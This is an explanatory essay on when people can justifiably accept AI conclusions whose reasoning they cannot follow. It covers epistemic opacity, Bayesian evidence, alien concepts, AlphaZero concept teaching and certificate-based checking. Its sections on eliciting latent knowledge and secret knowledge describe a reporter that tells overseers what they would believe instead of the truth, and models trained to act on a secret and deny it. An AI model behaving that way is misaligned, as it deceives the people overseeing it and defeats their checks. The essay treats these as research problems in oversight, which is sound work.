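# Justifying acceptance of AI conclusions whose reasoning the evaluator cannot check

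## What does it mean that an evaluator cannot check an AI's reasoning?

AI systems now produce mathematical proofs, medical readings and practical advice through reasoning that the people who receive them often cannot follow. The evaluator is the person or institution that must decide whether to use the result, such as a journal editor, a doctor, a minister or a court. The evaluator's problem belongs to epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief, and it is older than AI. Patients act on diagnoses they could never have reached, and physicists rely on instruments whose electronics they have not examined. In those cases someone else can usually follow the reasoning, but with an AI there may be no one who can.

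Three cases show the range, starting with a long proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 in roughly 17 million lines of computer code, more than any human could digest.

Another example is the reading of a medical scan. Mayo Clinic researchers built REDMOD, a model that searches for early pancreatic cancer on CT scans that doctors had originally read as normal. It combines hundreds of measurements of tissue texture into a risk score. GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT more than a year before diagnosis* reports that, on a separate test set, REDMOD flagged 73.0% of the scans from patients who later turned out to have the disease, a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Two abdominal radiologists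 caught 38.9%. REDMOD correctly cleared 81.1% of the other scans, though the radiologists sometimes did better on that measure.

In the last case, which is imaginary, a government at war asks an AI whether to accept a ceasefire offer, and the AI advises against it. Whatever the government does, it will never see how the other choice would have turned out, and its members may disagree about what a good outcome would be.

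### Epistemic opacity

The usual term for the evaluator's position, epistemic opacity, comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defined a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Roughly, an element is relevant if it bears on whether the result is justified. Humphreys called a process *essentially* opaque to X, a stronger condition, if X's nature makes it impossible for X ever to know all those elements.

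When we call an AI system opaque, we need to specify the person, X, and the time, t, because opacity depends on both. One mathematician may regard a step in a proof as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to state. A proof that omits the step may therefore be opaque to a student and clear to a specialist. Opacity can also change over time as people learn. Humphreys considered equations that only a computer can handle at present, and argued that if mathematicians found exact solutions to them, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear.

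The definition is also very strict, since not knowing one element of a process is enough to make it opaque. By that standard, a thermometer is opaque to most people. Humphreys noted that philosophers of science have long argued over whether the user of an instrument needs to know what happens between input and output. So calling a process opaque means that the evaluator does not fully know how it works, which leaves open whether the evaluator may accept its result.

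It also leaves open what causes the ignorance, and the simulation literature is less helpful on this point. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* quotes an earlier book in which Humphreys imagined slowing a computation down until a person could examine each step. This would make the process transparent, so Humphreys concluded that the need for speed was the root of all opacity in the field. That may be right for a simulation of known equations, but it looks wrong for a neural network, the kind of system behind most current AI. A neural network's computation is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and a person could check each one at a slower speed and still not know why the result was "door" or "wolf".

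### Four obstacles

It helps, then, to separate the reasons why an evaluator might fail to follow an AI's reasoning, because they call for different remedies.

Sometimes the reasoning is too long for one person to check. Every line of a formal proof may be elementary, but at a minute a line and forty hours a week, one reader would need more than 130 years to get through 17 million lines. Dividing the work among many readers shortens the time, but then nobody has followed the whole argument, which large scientific collaborations already accept.

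Sometimes an evaluator cannot check an AI's reasoning because it is hidden. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) describes a rescue robot that a police officer steers through a suspected bomb laboratory. The officer's screen shows a label and a confidence score, such as "door, 100%". Hundreds of developers may have contributed to the software that produces the label, and the officer cannot see how well they worked or what they tested. The officer lacks access, which disclosure or tools for inspecting the system might partly provide.

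The reasoning may also be beyond the evaluator's competence, even when it is fully visible and short enough to read. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge directed the work, but Claude's technical advances went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Ordinarily, the evaluator can consult a better-qualified colleague or study more. Neither works if no human is qualified, though that can change with time.

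Finally, the reasoning may rest on categories or standards that the evaluator does not have. Humphreys borrows an example of missing categories from the physicist Steven Weinberg, in which a computer follows every molecule in a glass of water and prints out all the positions. The printout omits nothing about the molecules, but a reader without the concepts of temperature or turbulence would not find either in it. REDMOD's texture features pose a milder version of this problem. An engineer can write down the formula for each, but a radiologist who has learned to look for a mass has no ready equivalent for most of them. The study's senior author, Ajit Goenka, describes the relevant information as "below the threshold of human visual perception".

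An evaluator may also understand an AI's reasoning but not share the standard it relies on. Suppose the AI that advises against the ceasefire multiplies the badness of each outcome by its probability, and a one-in-five-hundred chance of a much larger war later decides the sum. A minister might accept every fact and every probability and still hold that so remote a chance should not outweigh lives that a ceasefire would almost certainly save now. Further disclosure will not give the minister and the AI a shared rule about what makes an argument good.

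Real cases combine these obstacles. The doctor who receives a score from REDMOD cannot see how the model computed it, and the score also depends on features the doctor does not use. Showing the doctor the computation would therefore remove only part of the difficulty.

### Conclusion and reasoning, belief and acceptance

All four obstacles concern the AI's reasoning, but the evaluator has to decide whether to accept its conclusion, the claim the AI puts forward. A true conclusion can come from bad reasoning. Durán recalls an image classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves and relied on the snow in the background. Such a classifier correctly labels a wolf in snow, but it will also label a husky in snow as a wolf. An evaluator can also test a conclusion without checking the reasoning behind it. For example, a doctor who receives a flag from REDMOD can order an endoscopic ultrasound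 and take a tissue sample. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *The Open-Box Fallacy* that a system can be opaque inside and still be open to outside checks for some narrow use.

An evaluator can believe a conclusion, which means holding it true, or accept it, which means using it as a premise for action or further work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes acceptance as more voluntary than belief and more closely tied to a particular practical situation, and it gives examples of each without the other. In Bas van Fraassen's account of science, a researcher often accepts a theory as a basis for research without thinking it literally true. In Michael Bratman's example, someone may sincerely believe that a ladder is stable but decline to accept that it is until they have tested it, because a fall would be serious.

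Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that acceptance depends on context, so a person can reasonably accept a claim for one purpose but not for another. Gauderis (2014), in *On Theoretical and Practical Doxastic Attitudes*, separates how likely a person thinks a claim is from the circumstances in which they would let their reasoning and actions depend on it. Those circumstances vary with what the person stands to gain if the claim is true and lose if it is false. A doctor might proceed as though a flagged patient has a hidden tumour when deciding whether to order an ultrasound, but not when deciding whether to remove the pancreas, even though the doctor is equally confident both times, because a mistaken operation would do more harm than an unnecessary ultrasound.

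Most practical questions about AI conclusions are about acceptance. An evaluator who is unsure what to believe can suspend judgement indefinitely, but has to decide whether to accept an AI's conclusion about a ceasefire offer before the offer expires.

### Justification and defeaters

Philosophers disagree about whether a person must be able to state their justification for accepting a conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, internalists require that the thinker be able to find good enough reasons by reflection. Externalists deny that any such condition is necessary. On the best-known externalist view, process reliabilism, a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not anyone knows that it does.

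Suppose two doctors both act on REDMOD's flags. One has read the validation study and can cite its error rates, while the other simply does what the screen suggests. If the process is reliable, an externalist can call both doctors justified, but an internalist would say this only of the doctor who can give a justification. *Internalism and externalism in epistemology* (Vahid, 2017) describes problems for both views. Externalism explains well why justified beliefs tend to be true, but it accounts poorly for the believer's own perspective. Most people feel that someone who has been perfectly deceived all their life, with experiences exactly like ours, is as justified as we are, even though no reliable process produced their beliefs.

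The disagreement matters in practice for an evaluator. Schmidt and Blatt point out that people deciding whether to rely on a system can judge its reliability only from their own evidence. A doctor or a minister may also have to defend the decision to other people. External justification may be enough for knowledge but no help in defending a decision at an inquest. It also depends on the user as well as the machine. Schmidt and Blatt observe that a novice who reads "door, 100%" may conclude that the robot certainly faces a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Both see the same output, but only the more careful reader forms beliefs by a reliable process.

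Either sort of justification can be lost. A defeater is information that removes or weakens a justification one would otherwise have. Some defeaters are evidence that the conclusion is false, as when the tissue sample comes back healthy. Others show that the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, whether or not it is true. Durán gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance software reused modules that had worked on every flight of Ariane 4. The new rocket flew differently, a number for its horizontal velocity grew too large for the space the program had set aside for it, and the rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. An engineer who had noticed the difference beforehand would have lost the reason for expecting the flight to succeed, even without proof that it would fail.

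How much a single error should count is disputed. Humphreys has argued that one egregious mistake, such as a face-recognition system naming an innocent person as a suspect, can justify no longer calling a system reliable, even if the mistake barely changes the error rate. Durán takes the objection seriously but replies that the idea of reliability can withstand it, given the right conditions for suspending or revising one's assessment.

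### Three possible grounds

An evaluator who cannot follow the reasoning has three main things to fall back on.

Verification tests an AI's conclusion or reasoning without relying on the AI's word. Konrad and colleagues describe three kinds of verifier. Formal verifiers, such as proof-checking programs, are decisive within a specified formal system. Empirical verifiers, such as clinical trials, give probabilistic answers. Social verifiers are institutions that check decisions affecting people's rights or opportunities. A proof can be checked formally and a scan empirically, but institutional review may be the only check available for the ceasefire.

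Testimony is a speaker's word, taken as a reason to believe what the speaker says. People know their own dates of birth and most of their geography this way. Institutions back the testimony of experts. Konrad and colleagues note that a surgeon's patients need no theory of how she thinks, because much of their assurance comes from examinations, monitoring, liability and the threat of her losing her licence. It is less clear whether anything similar holds for an AI. Koskinen (2023) argues that scientists can only rely on AI applications, not trust them, because the applications are not responsible agents.

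A track record is a source's past answers, scored independently of the source. REDMOD has one because later diagnoses showed which of the old scans came from patients with cancer. An evaluator can use a track record without taking a view on how the source reasons or whether it is sincere, but needs past cases with known answers and some reason to think the new case resembles them. Computational reliabilism, a theory Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018, makes this sort of reliability the basis for believing the results of opaque systems.

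### How much a piece of evidence is worth

Any of these grounds can be strong or weak, and a rule of probability theory, Bayes' theorem, gives a way to say how strong. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

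Suppose an AI makes a claim of a kind that is true one time in a hundred, and the claim passes a check that 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones pass. The claim then has about a 16% chance of being true, though many people would be about 95% sure of it. Of 10,000 such claims, 100 are true and 95 of those pass, while 9,900 are false and 495 of those pass. So 95 of the 590 claims that pass are true, which is about 16%.

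A second check with the same pass rates would multiply the odds by 19 again and raise the probability to about 78%, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Repeating the same check adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes each time. The 5% is also open to question, because it comes from testing the check on a particular set of false claims, and an AI may produce different and more persuasive ones.

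The same arithmetic applies to the scan. From the published figures, a flag from REDMOD has a likelihood ratio of 0.730 ÷ 0.189, a little under 4. If one patient in a hundred at a clinic had a hidden pancreatic cancer, a flag would raise that patient's probability from 1% to just under 4%. That might justify an ultrasound, but it is far too low to justify surgery. This calculation assumes the test figures would hold in the clinic. Goenka told GI & Hepatology News that cancers were more common in the test set than they would be in real high-risk patients, and that nobody had yet tested the model at the true rate. The government with the ceasefire offer can still ask how much more likely the AI would be to advise refusal if refusal were right than if it were wrong, but it has no scored record of similar advice to work out the answer.

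## What if the AI thinks in categories the evaluator does not have?

REDMOD's texture features are unfamiliar to radiologists, but everyone involved means the same thing by "cancer". Another AI might use categories that people lack even for its conclusions, so that nobody could put into words what it had detected. Philosophers debated whether a way of thinking could be that foreign long before anyone built a machine that might think that way.

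### Davidson's argument against untranslatable schemes

A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for sorting experience. Conceptual relativists hold that two schemes can differ so much that the beliefs of people who use one have no counterparts in the other. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that this idea makes no sense. He proposed to study schemes through languages. If one language can be translated into another, their speakers can share a scheme, so people with different schemes would have to speak languages that cannot be translated into each other.

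Suppose we meet creatures whose sounds we cannot translate at all. To credit them with a conceptual scheme, we would need some reason other than translation to think that the sounds are a language. The common relativist claim that a language organises the world does not give us one. Organising a closet means arranging the things in it, and if we can tell that the creatures group shoes and shirts differently from us, we have already translated some of their words for shoes and shirts.

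Relativists also say that a language fits experience. Davidson replied that a theory that fits all possible evidence is a true theory, so the relativist needs a language whose sentences are mostly true but untranslatable. He argued that we understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true only by translating it. For example, when we say that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, we translate the German sentence into English.

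Smaller failures of translation do make sense, because we can describe them against the background of what translates well. Davidson's example is a companion who watches a ketch sail past and admires the "handsome yawl", a similar kind of boat. The companion may have misjudged the boat, or may use the word "yawl" differently. If their eyesight is good and the view is clear, we will probably decide that they use the word differently, but only because we assume that they are right about most other things. Davidson thought that we have to make this assumption to interpret anyone, so we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from our own.

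Davidson's argument offers an evaluator limited reassurance, because a doctor might share almost every concept with a diagnostic system and still lack the one on which a particular diagnosis depends. Davidson was also writing about speakers, who have beliefs and intentions, and an image classifier may have neither.

### Kuhn: learning what one cannot translate

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, made a weaker claim that fits the AI case better. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1983) recalled that he and Paul Feyerabend had both noticed that terms such as "force" and "mass" change their meaning when scientists adopt a new theory. They held that some terms of one theory then cannot be defined in the vocabulary of the other. They called such theories incommensurable, a mathematical word for lengths with no common measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia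 of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* calls this taxonomic incommensurability, to distinguish it from disagreements over standards of reasoning, such as how much weight to give simplicity and accuracy.

Davidson objected that Kuhn explained older science brilliantly in modern language, which should be impossible if one could not be translated into the other. Kuhn's later distinction, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, between translating a language and learning it helps to answer him. A historian who opens Aristotle's physics finds passages that seem absurd until they realize that the word usually translated as "motion" covers every change with a beginning and an end point, not just changes of place. The historian can learn to read Aristotle fluently and still have no modern sentence that captures the full meaning of one of his sentences. Kuhn accepted that, with enough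 effort and imagination, a speaker of one language can come to understand anything said in another.

Kuhn also described how this learning works. Physics students rarely learn the Newtonian concept of force from a definition. Their teachers show them examples, such as a stretched spring, and similar-looking cases that don't involve a force. Children tend to think that a thrown ball needs a force to keep it moving and that a falling stone does not. To a Newtonian, forces act on both, and the only force-free motion is in a straight line at constant speed. Kuhn remembered a lecturer sliding a block of ice across a sheet of glass to undo his earlier intuition. Students also have to learn several terms at once. From Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, they learn both part of what "mass" means and how bodies behave.

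If an AI's categories are foreign in this way, people may be able to learn them from examples even when nobody can define them. But someone who already uses a category has to pick the examples, and there may be no human who uses the AI's categories.

### Alien contents

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue that AI systems could have "alien contents", meanings that human languages cannot express. They imagine a town where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI searches data such as medical records, weather data and traffic logs, and finds a common factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor may be a disease that doctors have not named yet, or it may cut across categories like "disease" and "violence", so that people would struggle to say what sort of thing they were looking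 for.

They offer two replies to Davidson. The first is that we could recognise that a system sorts objects into groups even if none of our categories sorts them the same way. The second, which they give more weight, is that Davidson's method of interpretation works only on something with beliefs and desires, or at least rational action. Many AI systems may have none of these, so the method may not apply to them. The first reply seems compatible with much of what Davidson said, since he allowed for local gaps between languages that pick out the same objects. The second is a real disagreement about whether something without a mind like ours could have contents at all.

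Cappelen and Dever also warn that familiar words may not have their usual meanings when an AI produces them. If an AI prints "Lucie is high risk", we need a further argument to show that the output means that Lucie is high risk. Similarly, the reader of an alien's diary in Jennifer Lackey's example cannot assume that the writer shares our practices.

Cappelen and Dever think communication would still be possible, and describe two ways it could happen. In *bridging*, people find a concept of their own that is close to the AI's or overlaps with it, as a verbal description captures part of what a painting shows. In *integration*, people acquire the AI's concept. The easy way to do this is to coin a word, such as "gloobish", and stipulate that it means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". People could then use the word, but they would learn nothing about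 the feature from it. Ideally "gloobish" would come to mean the feature itself, as ordinary words can when their users defer to experts. They are unsure that this would work, because deferring to a source may involve respecting it as someone who knows more, and an AI may not be a suitable object of respect.

### Two categories that fit the same past

An evaluator cannot conclude that an AI's category is the same as a human one just because the two have matched in every past case. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

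Suppose every emerald examined so far was green. Define "grue" to mean either examined before midnight tonight and green, or not examined before then and blue. Every emerald examined so far is then also grue, so these observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald dug up tomorrow will be green if all emeralds are green, and blue if all emeralds are grue.

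The past emeralds have a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two hypotheses, so by Bayes' theorem another million of them would not change the odds. Anyone who prefers "green" must have had a reason to prefer it before looking at the emeralds.

Goodman argued that "grue" is no more of a trick than "green", even though its definition mentions a time. He added a partner word, "bleen", for things that are examined before midnight and found to be blue, or that are not examined before then and are green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before midnight, and otherwise bleen", and would think our word was the trick. Goodman proposed instead that people may extend a category to new cases if it has a history of use in successful predictions. A feature that a neural network has just learned has no such history.

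Durán's husky classifier had the same problem, because "wolf" and "animal in snow" applied to much the same training photographs. Once people suspect that the classifier relies on snow, they can test this by collecting photographs of huskies in snow and wolves on grass. But if a classifier relies on a feature nobody has a concept for, people don't know which photographs to collect.

The human category may also be the wrong one. The philosopher Cameron Buckner discussed this in a 2020 article, *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. For example, the network may label an altered picture of a dog as a cat, even though the picture looks unchanged to a person. Most people took such errors as proof that networks get things badly wrong.

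In 2019, however, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on pictures altered in this way, using the apparently wrong labels. The network then classified unaltered pictures far better than chance, so the invisible alterations must have contained patterns that really do correlate with cats.

Buckner argued that such features might be real patterns that humans cannot see, or artefacts of how networks process images, and that even an artefact can be useful to people who understand it. For instance, the pitch we hear from a passing siren differs from the note the siren is playing, but the change in pitch is a good guide to the ambulance's speed. Whether a person can recognise a feature is therefore a poor test of whether to rely on it.

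### Race in medical images

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes a real example. The team trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible. They scored the networks on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that a network always rates a patient who belongs to a group above one who does not. The networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data. They scored 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

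The team then looked for an explanation in terms that doctors would recognise. Body-mass index alone gave a score of only 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Removing bone density information made little difference, and in most cases one ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. The networks kept their high scores on images filtered until no anatomy was visible. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify anything in the images that explained the result.

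Researchers have since found part of the answer, and it is fairly ordinary. In December 2022, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reported that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, did not carry over well, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large samples of patients. For chest X-rays, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that how staff take and process the image affects what a network can infer. Correcting for this also reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency to label sick patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others.

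*RadDiff* (2026) describes a system that compares two sets of scans and puts the differences into words. Its developers trained a network to predict race on 15,000 chest X-rays, took the ones that it labelled White or Asian with more than 95% confidence, and had the system describe how the two sets differed. They concluded that non-biological factors largely explain how such networks predict race. This is an example of bridging, and other bridges might share its limitation. The system can find only differences that English can describe, and the network may also have been using others.

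The explanation is probably incomplete. Gichoya and colleagues had already found that networks trained on images from a single hospital, or a single type of equipment, could predict race. A diagnostic system may also be able to infer race without using it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) found about as much information about race in networks trained to detect a single disease as in a network trained on everyday photographs. This suggests that the diagnostic networks had learned to use race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all.

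An evaluator should therefore be slow to conclude that a feature has no human description. One feature that nobody could describe in 2022 turned out to depend partly on how staff had taken the X-ray. Even without that explanation, hospitals could check whether a diagnostic system was missing disease more often in Black patients. They needed only the patients' recorded race, the system's outputs and the correct diagnoses.

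### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers the best evidence that people can learn a category from an AI. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reported that researchers could still predict many human chess concepts from the activity inside its neural network. Davidson would have expected any two players who understood chess to share many concepts. It remained unclear whether AlphaZero also had concepts that people lacked, and whether people could learn them.

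Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to test this. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and assumed that each one corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, which they could write as a list of numbers, v. When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared the continuation it chose with ones it had rated as worse, and solved this problem:

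**minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t**

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's internal activity at step t of the chosen continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a worse one. The product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition requires the concept to be at least as strong at each step of the chosen continuation as at the same step of the worse one. The inequality is reversed for plans meant to avoid something. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v, keeps the concept simple by setting most of those numbers to zero.

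This produced many candidate concepts, some of them familiar ideas and others useful in only one position. The team first kept the concepts that another AI could learn. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version less than 20% of the time on the relevant positions. They trained it on some positions that illustrated a concept and tested it on others. Students trained on these positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

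The researchers then discarded 27.1% of the remaining concepts because they were not consistently easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games. They had some reason to expect new concepts, since in one late layer of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the test. They first solved a set of puzzles built around three or four concepts each. Next they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without explanations or concept labels. Finally they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

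| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

One of the puzzles shows what the grandmasters were learning. Most strong players would develop a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the enemy king, then retreats it to that same square. Some moves later it gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which is nine points for six by the usual count. The sacrifice works only because of the provoked pawn move. Strong players know all these ideas separately, but one grandmaster called a plan based on the same concept "not natural". Schut and colleagues admit that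 it is unclear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. The grandmaster who studied it still improved from none of four correct to two of four, which is very close to how Kuhn thought students learn "force".

Schut and colleagues tested only four grandmasters and call the study a proof of concept. The later puzzles may have been easier. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may also have simply learned to look for stranger moves. They could have checked this by giving other grandmasters unrelated AlphaZero puzzles to study, but they used such a comparison group only with the AI students. The method also selected concepts that another network could learn from examples, so it cannot show how much of AlphaZero's skill is beyond teaching. Few evaluators have both a world champion's expertise and the time to study an AI's habits.

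### Eliciting latent knowledge

A chess player can see the whole board, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) describes a harder problem, in which an AI has information that the evaluator lacks. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond is still there at the end. If a thief took the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the video would look fine. But the predictor's internal calculations might well include the theft, since the theft helps to explain what the camera shows. The AI would then have latent knowledge that the diamond is gone.

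Developers could train another network, the reporter, to extract this knowledge. It would take the predictor's internal activity as input and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They would train it on cases where people are confident of the answer and hope that it gave true answers in other cases.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has represented into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would think and gives that answer. They would answer the question about the diamond as follows.

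| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a photograph in its place | Diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

If the training data include only cases like the first two, both reporters fit them equally well. This is Goodman's problem again, because "the diamond is there" and "a person would think that the diamond is there" fit the same past cases but differ on the next one. Adding the third case would be worse, because people would label it wrongly and training would then favour the human simulator. Developers could install more cameras and label the cases more carefully, but a cleverer theft could still fool the people labelling them.

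Christiano, Cotra and Xu doubted that anyone could rely on simplicity to make training settle on the direct translator. If the predictor uses categories very unlike ours, translating them may be extremely complicated, and predicting what people will say may be easier. The three researchers also considered many other training strategies and looked for a situation in which each would fail.

Using a second AI as an interpreter does not remove the difficulty. Davidson (1974) imagined that we could translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and that a Saturnian claimed to translate Plutonian for us. We would have to ask how we knew that the Saturnian was translating, and if we relied on the Saturnian's own statement, we might wonder whether we had understood it. The developers of a reporter face the same question, and they have the further problem that they trained it to give answers that people think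 are right.

Since 2025, researchers have made progress on tasks where they can check the answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, describes a method that uses no human labels. It searches for a set of answers that the model finds mutually predictable and logically consistent, then trains the model on them. On tasks such as checking solutions to school mathematics problems, it did about as well as training on the correct answers. It failed when the category the researchers wanted was not already natural to the model, such as an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. A method like this avoids teaching the model to copy human mistakes. However, the answers a person would think correct can also form a consistent set, and they are a very natural category for a model trained on human writing, so consistency alone does not rule out a human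 simulator.

Also in 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a secret and deny knowing it. One model tailored its replies to a female user but would not admit that it took the user to be a woman. Several techniques helped an auditor discover the secret, including writing the first few words of the model's reply. The researchers could score these attempts because they had chosen the secrets themselves, and the secrets involved concepts everyone shares. The results are good evidence about hidden knowledge but weak evidence about knowledge in categories people do not have.

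### Stating the conclusion in shared terms

An evaluator can use an AI's unfamiliar category without understanding it, provided that the AI's conclusion is in familiar terms. A doctor can't act on a report that a patient is "gloobish", but can order a biopsy if the AI reports a pancreatic tumour. If biopsies find tumours much more often in patients for whom the AI reports one than in other patients, its report is evidence of a tumour, even though nobody can say what led the AI to make it.

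The test has to be in familiar terms too, or the evaluator will not know whether the conclusion has passed. A familiar test can still provide no evidence, meaning that its likelihood ratio is 1. The video from the vault is easy to understand, but if a thief puts a photograph in front of the camera, the video looks the same whether or not the diamond is there. Opening the vault and examining the stone would be a better test.

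## Can a conclusion be checked without following its reasoning?

Opening the vault shows whether the diamond is there, whatever went on inside the AI. Some mathematical conclusions can be tested just as directly and much more easily. If an AI reports that 8,633 is not a prime number, a person checking by hand might have to try two dozen possible divisors. But if the AI adds that 8,633 = 89 × 97, one multiplication is enough. For a number with hundreds of digits, finding the factors can take a huge amount of computing, while multiplying them still takes a fraction of a second.

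The factors 89 and 97 are a certificate, which is extra material supplied with a conclusion to make it easy to check. A check is sound if false claims rarely pass it, and complete if true claims usually do. Multiplying the factors is perfectly sound, because no two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give a prime. It is also perfectly complete, because every whole number greater than 1 that isn't prime has such a pair of factors. The check works equally well whether the AI found the factors by a new method or a lucky guess.

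### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

A case from October 2026 shows how much a certificate can settle. Much of the encryption on the internet uses elliptic curves. The curves in this case have the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, calculated with remainders after division by a large prime (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). Almost any value of b should be secure, as far as anyone knows, but in principle someone could choose b to make the encryption weak. The US standards institute, NIST, published its curves in 2000 and computed each b from an arbitrary number called a seed. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, which did not explain them. People had some reason to be suspicious, because the NSA had put a backdoor, a hidden weakness it could exploit, into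 a different standard.

Jerry Solinas, who had worked on the NIST elliptic curves at the NSA, remembered making the seeds by putting a joke sentence, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", through a hash function, which turns any text into a scrambled string of fixed length. He could not recall the exact words. Solinas died in 2023. Later that year, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for recovering the sentences.

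Three years later, an Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to find out where the seeds came from, without any hints. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the model guessed that the NSA had used an ordinary random number generator and compared 34 combinations of 1990s generators with the seeds. In several seeds, the leading binary digits of each block were always zero. The odds of this happening by chance were one in 5,810, but it is typical of a generator called lrand48. The model then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting point, which was the time on the computer's clock. All of this took less than half an hour.

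Anyone can check the result of that search without following the search itself. They can start the generator at 871696354, a computer timestamp from 16 August 1997, and collect the output 20 bytes at a time. The 1,842nd batch is the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing a separate version of the program to confirm this and then paying the reward.

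The starting time and the batch number are the certificate, and a match by coincidence is practically impossible. A seed has 160 binary digits, so it can take about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ values. Starting the generator at every second of two years and collecting 10,000 batches each time would produce only about 6 × 10¹¹ values. The probability that an unrelated seed would be among them is less than one in 10³⁶. Solinas had told the story of the sentence in apparent good faith, and Valsorda attributes the error to memory, but anyone who reruns the generator no longer has to decide whether to trust Solinas or the AI.

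Rerunning it also corrects mistakes in other accounts. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reported that the published seed was always the first to give a valid curve. Valsorda's list shows that the 876th batch from the same starting time as P-256 was also valid. NIST's standard or a related one used only ten of the 21 valid seeds on the list, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the rest.

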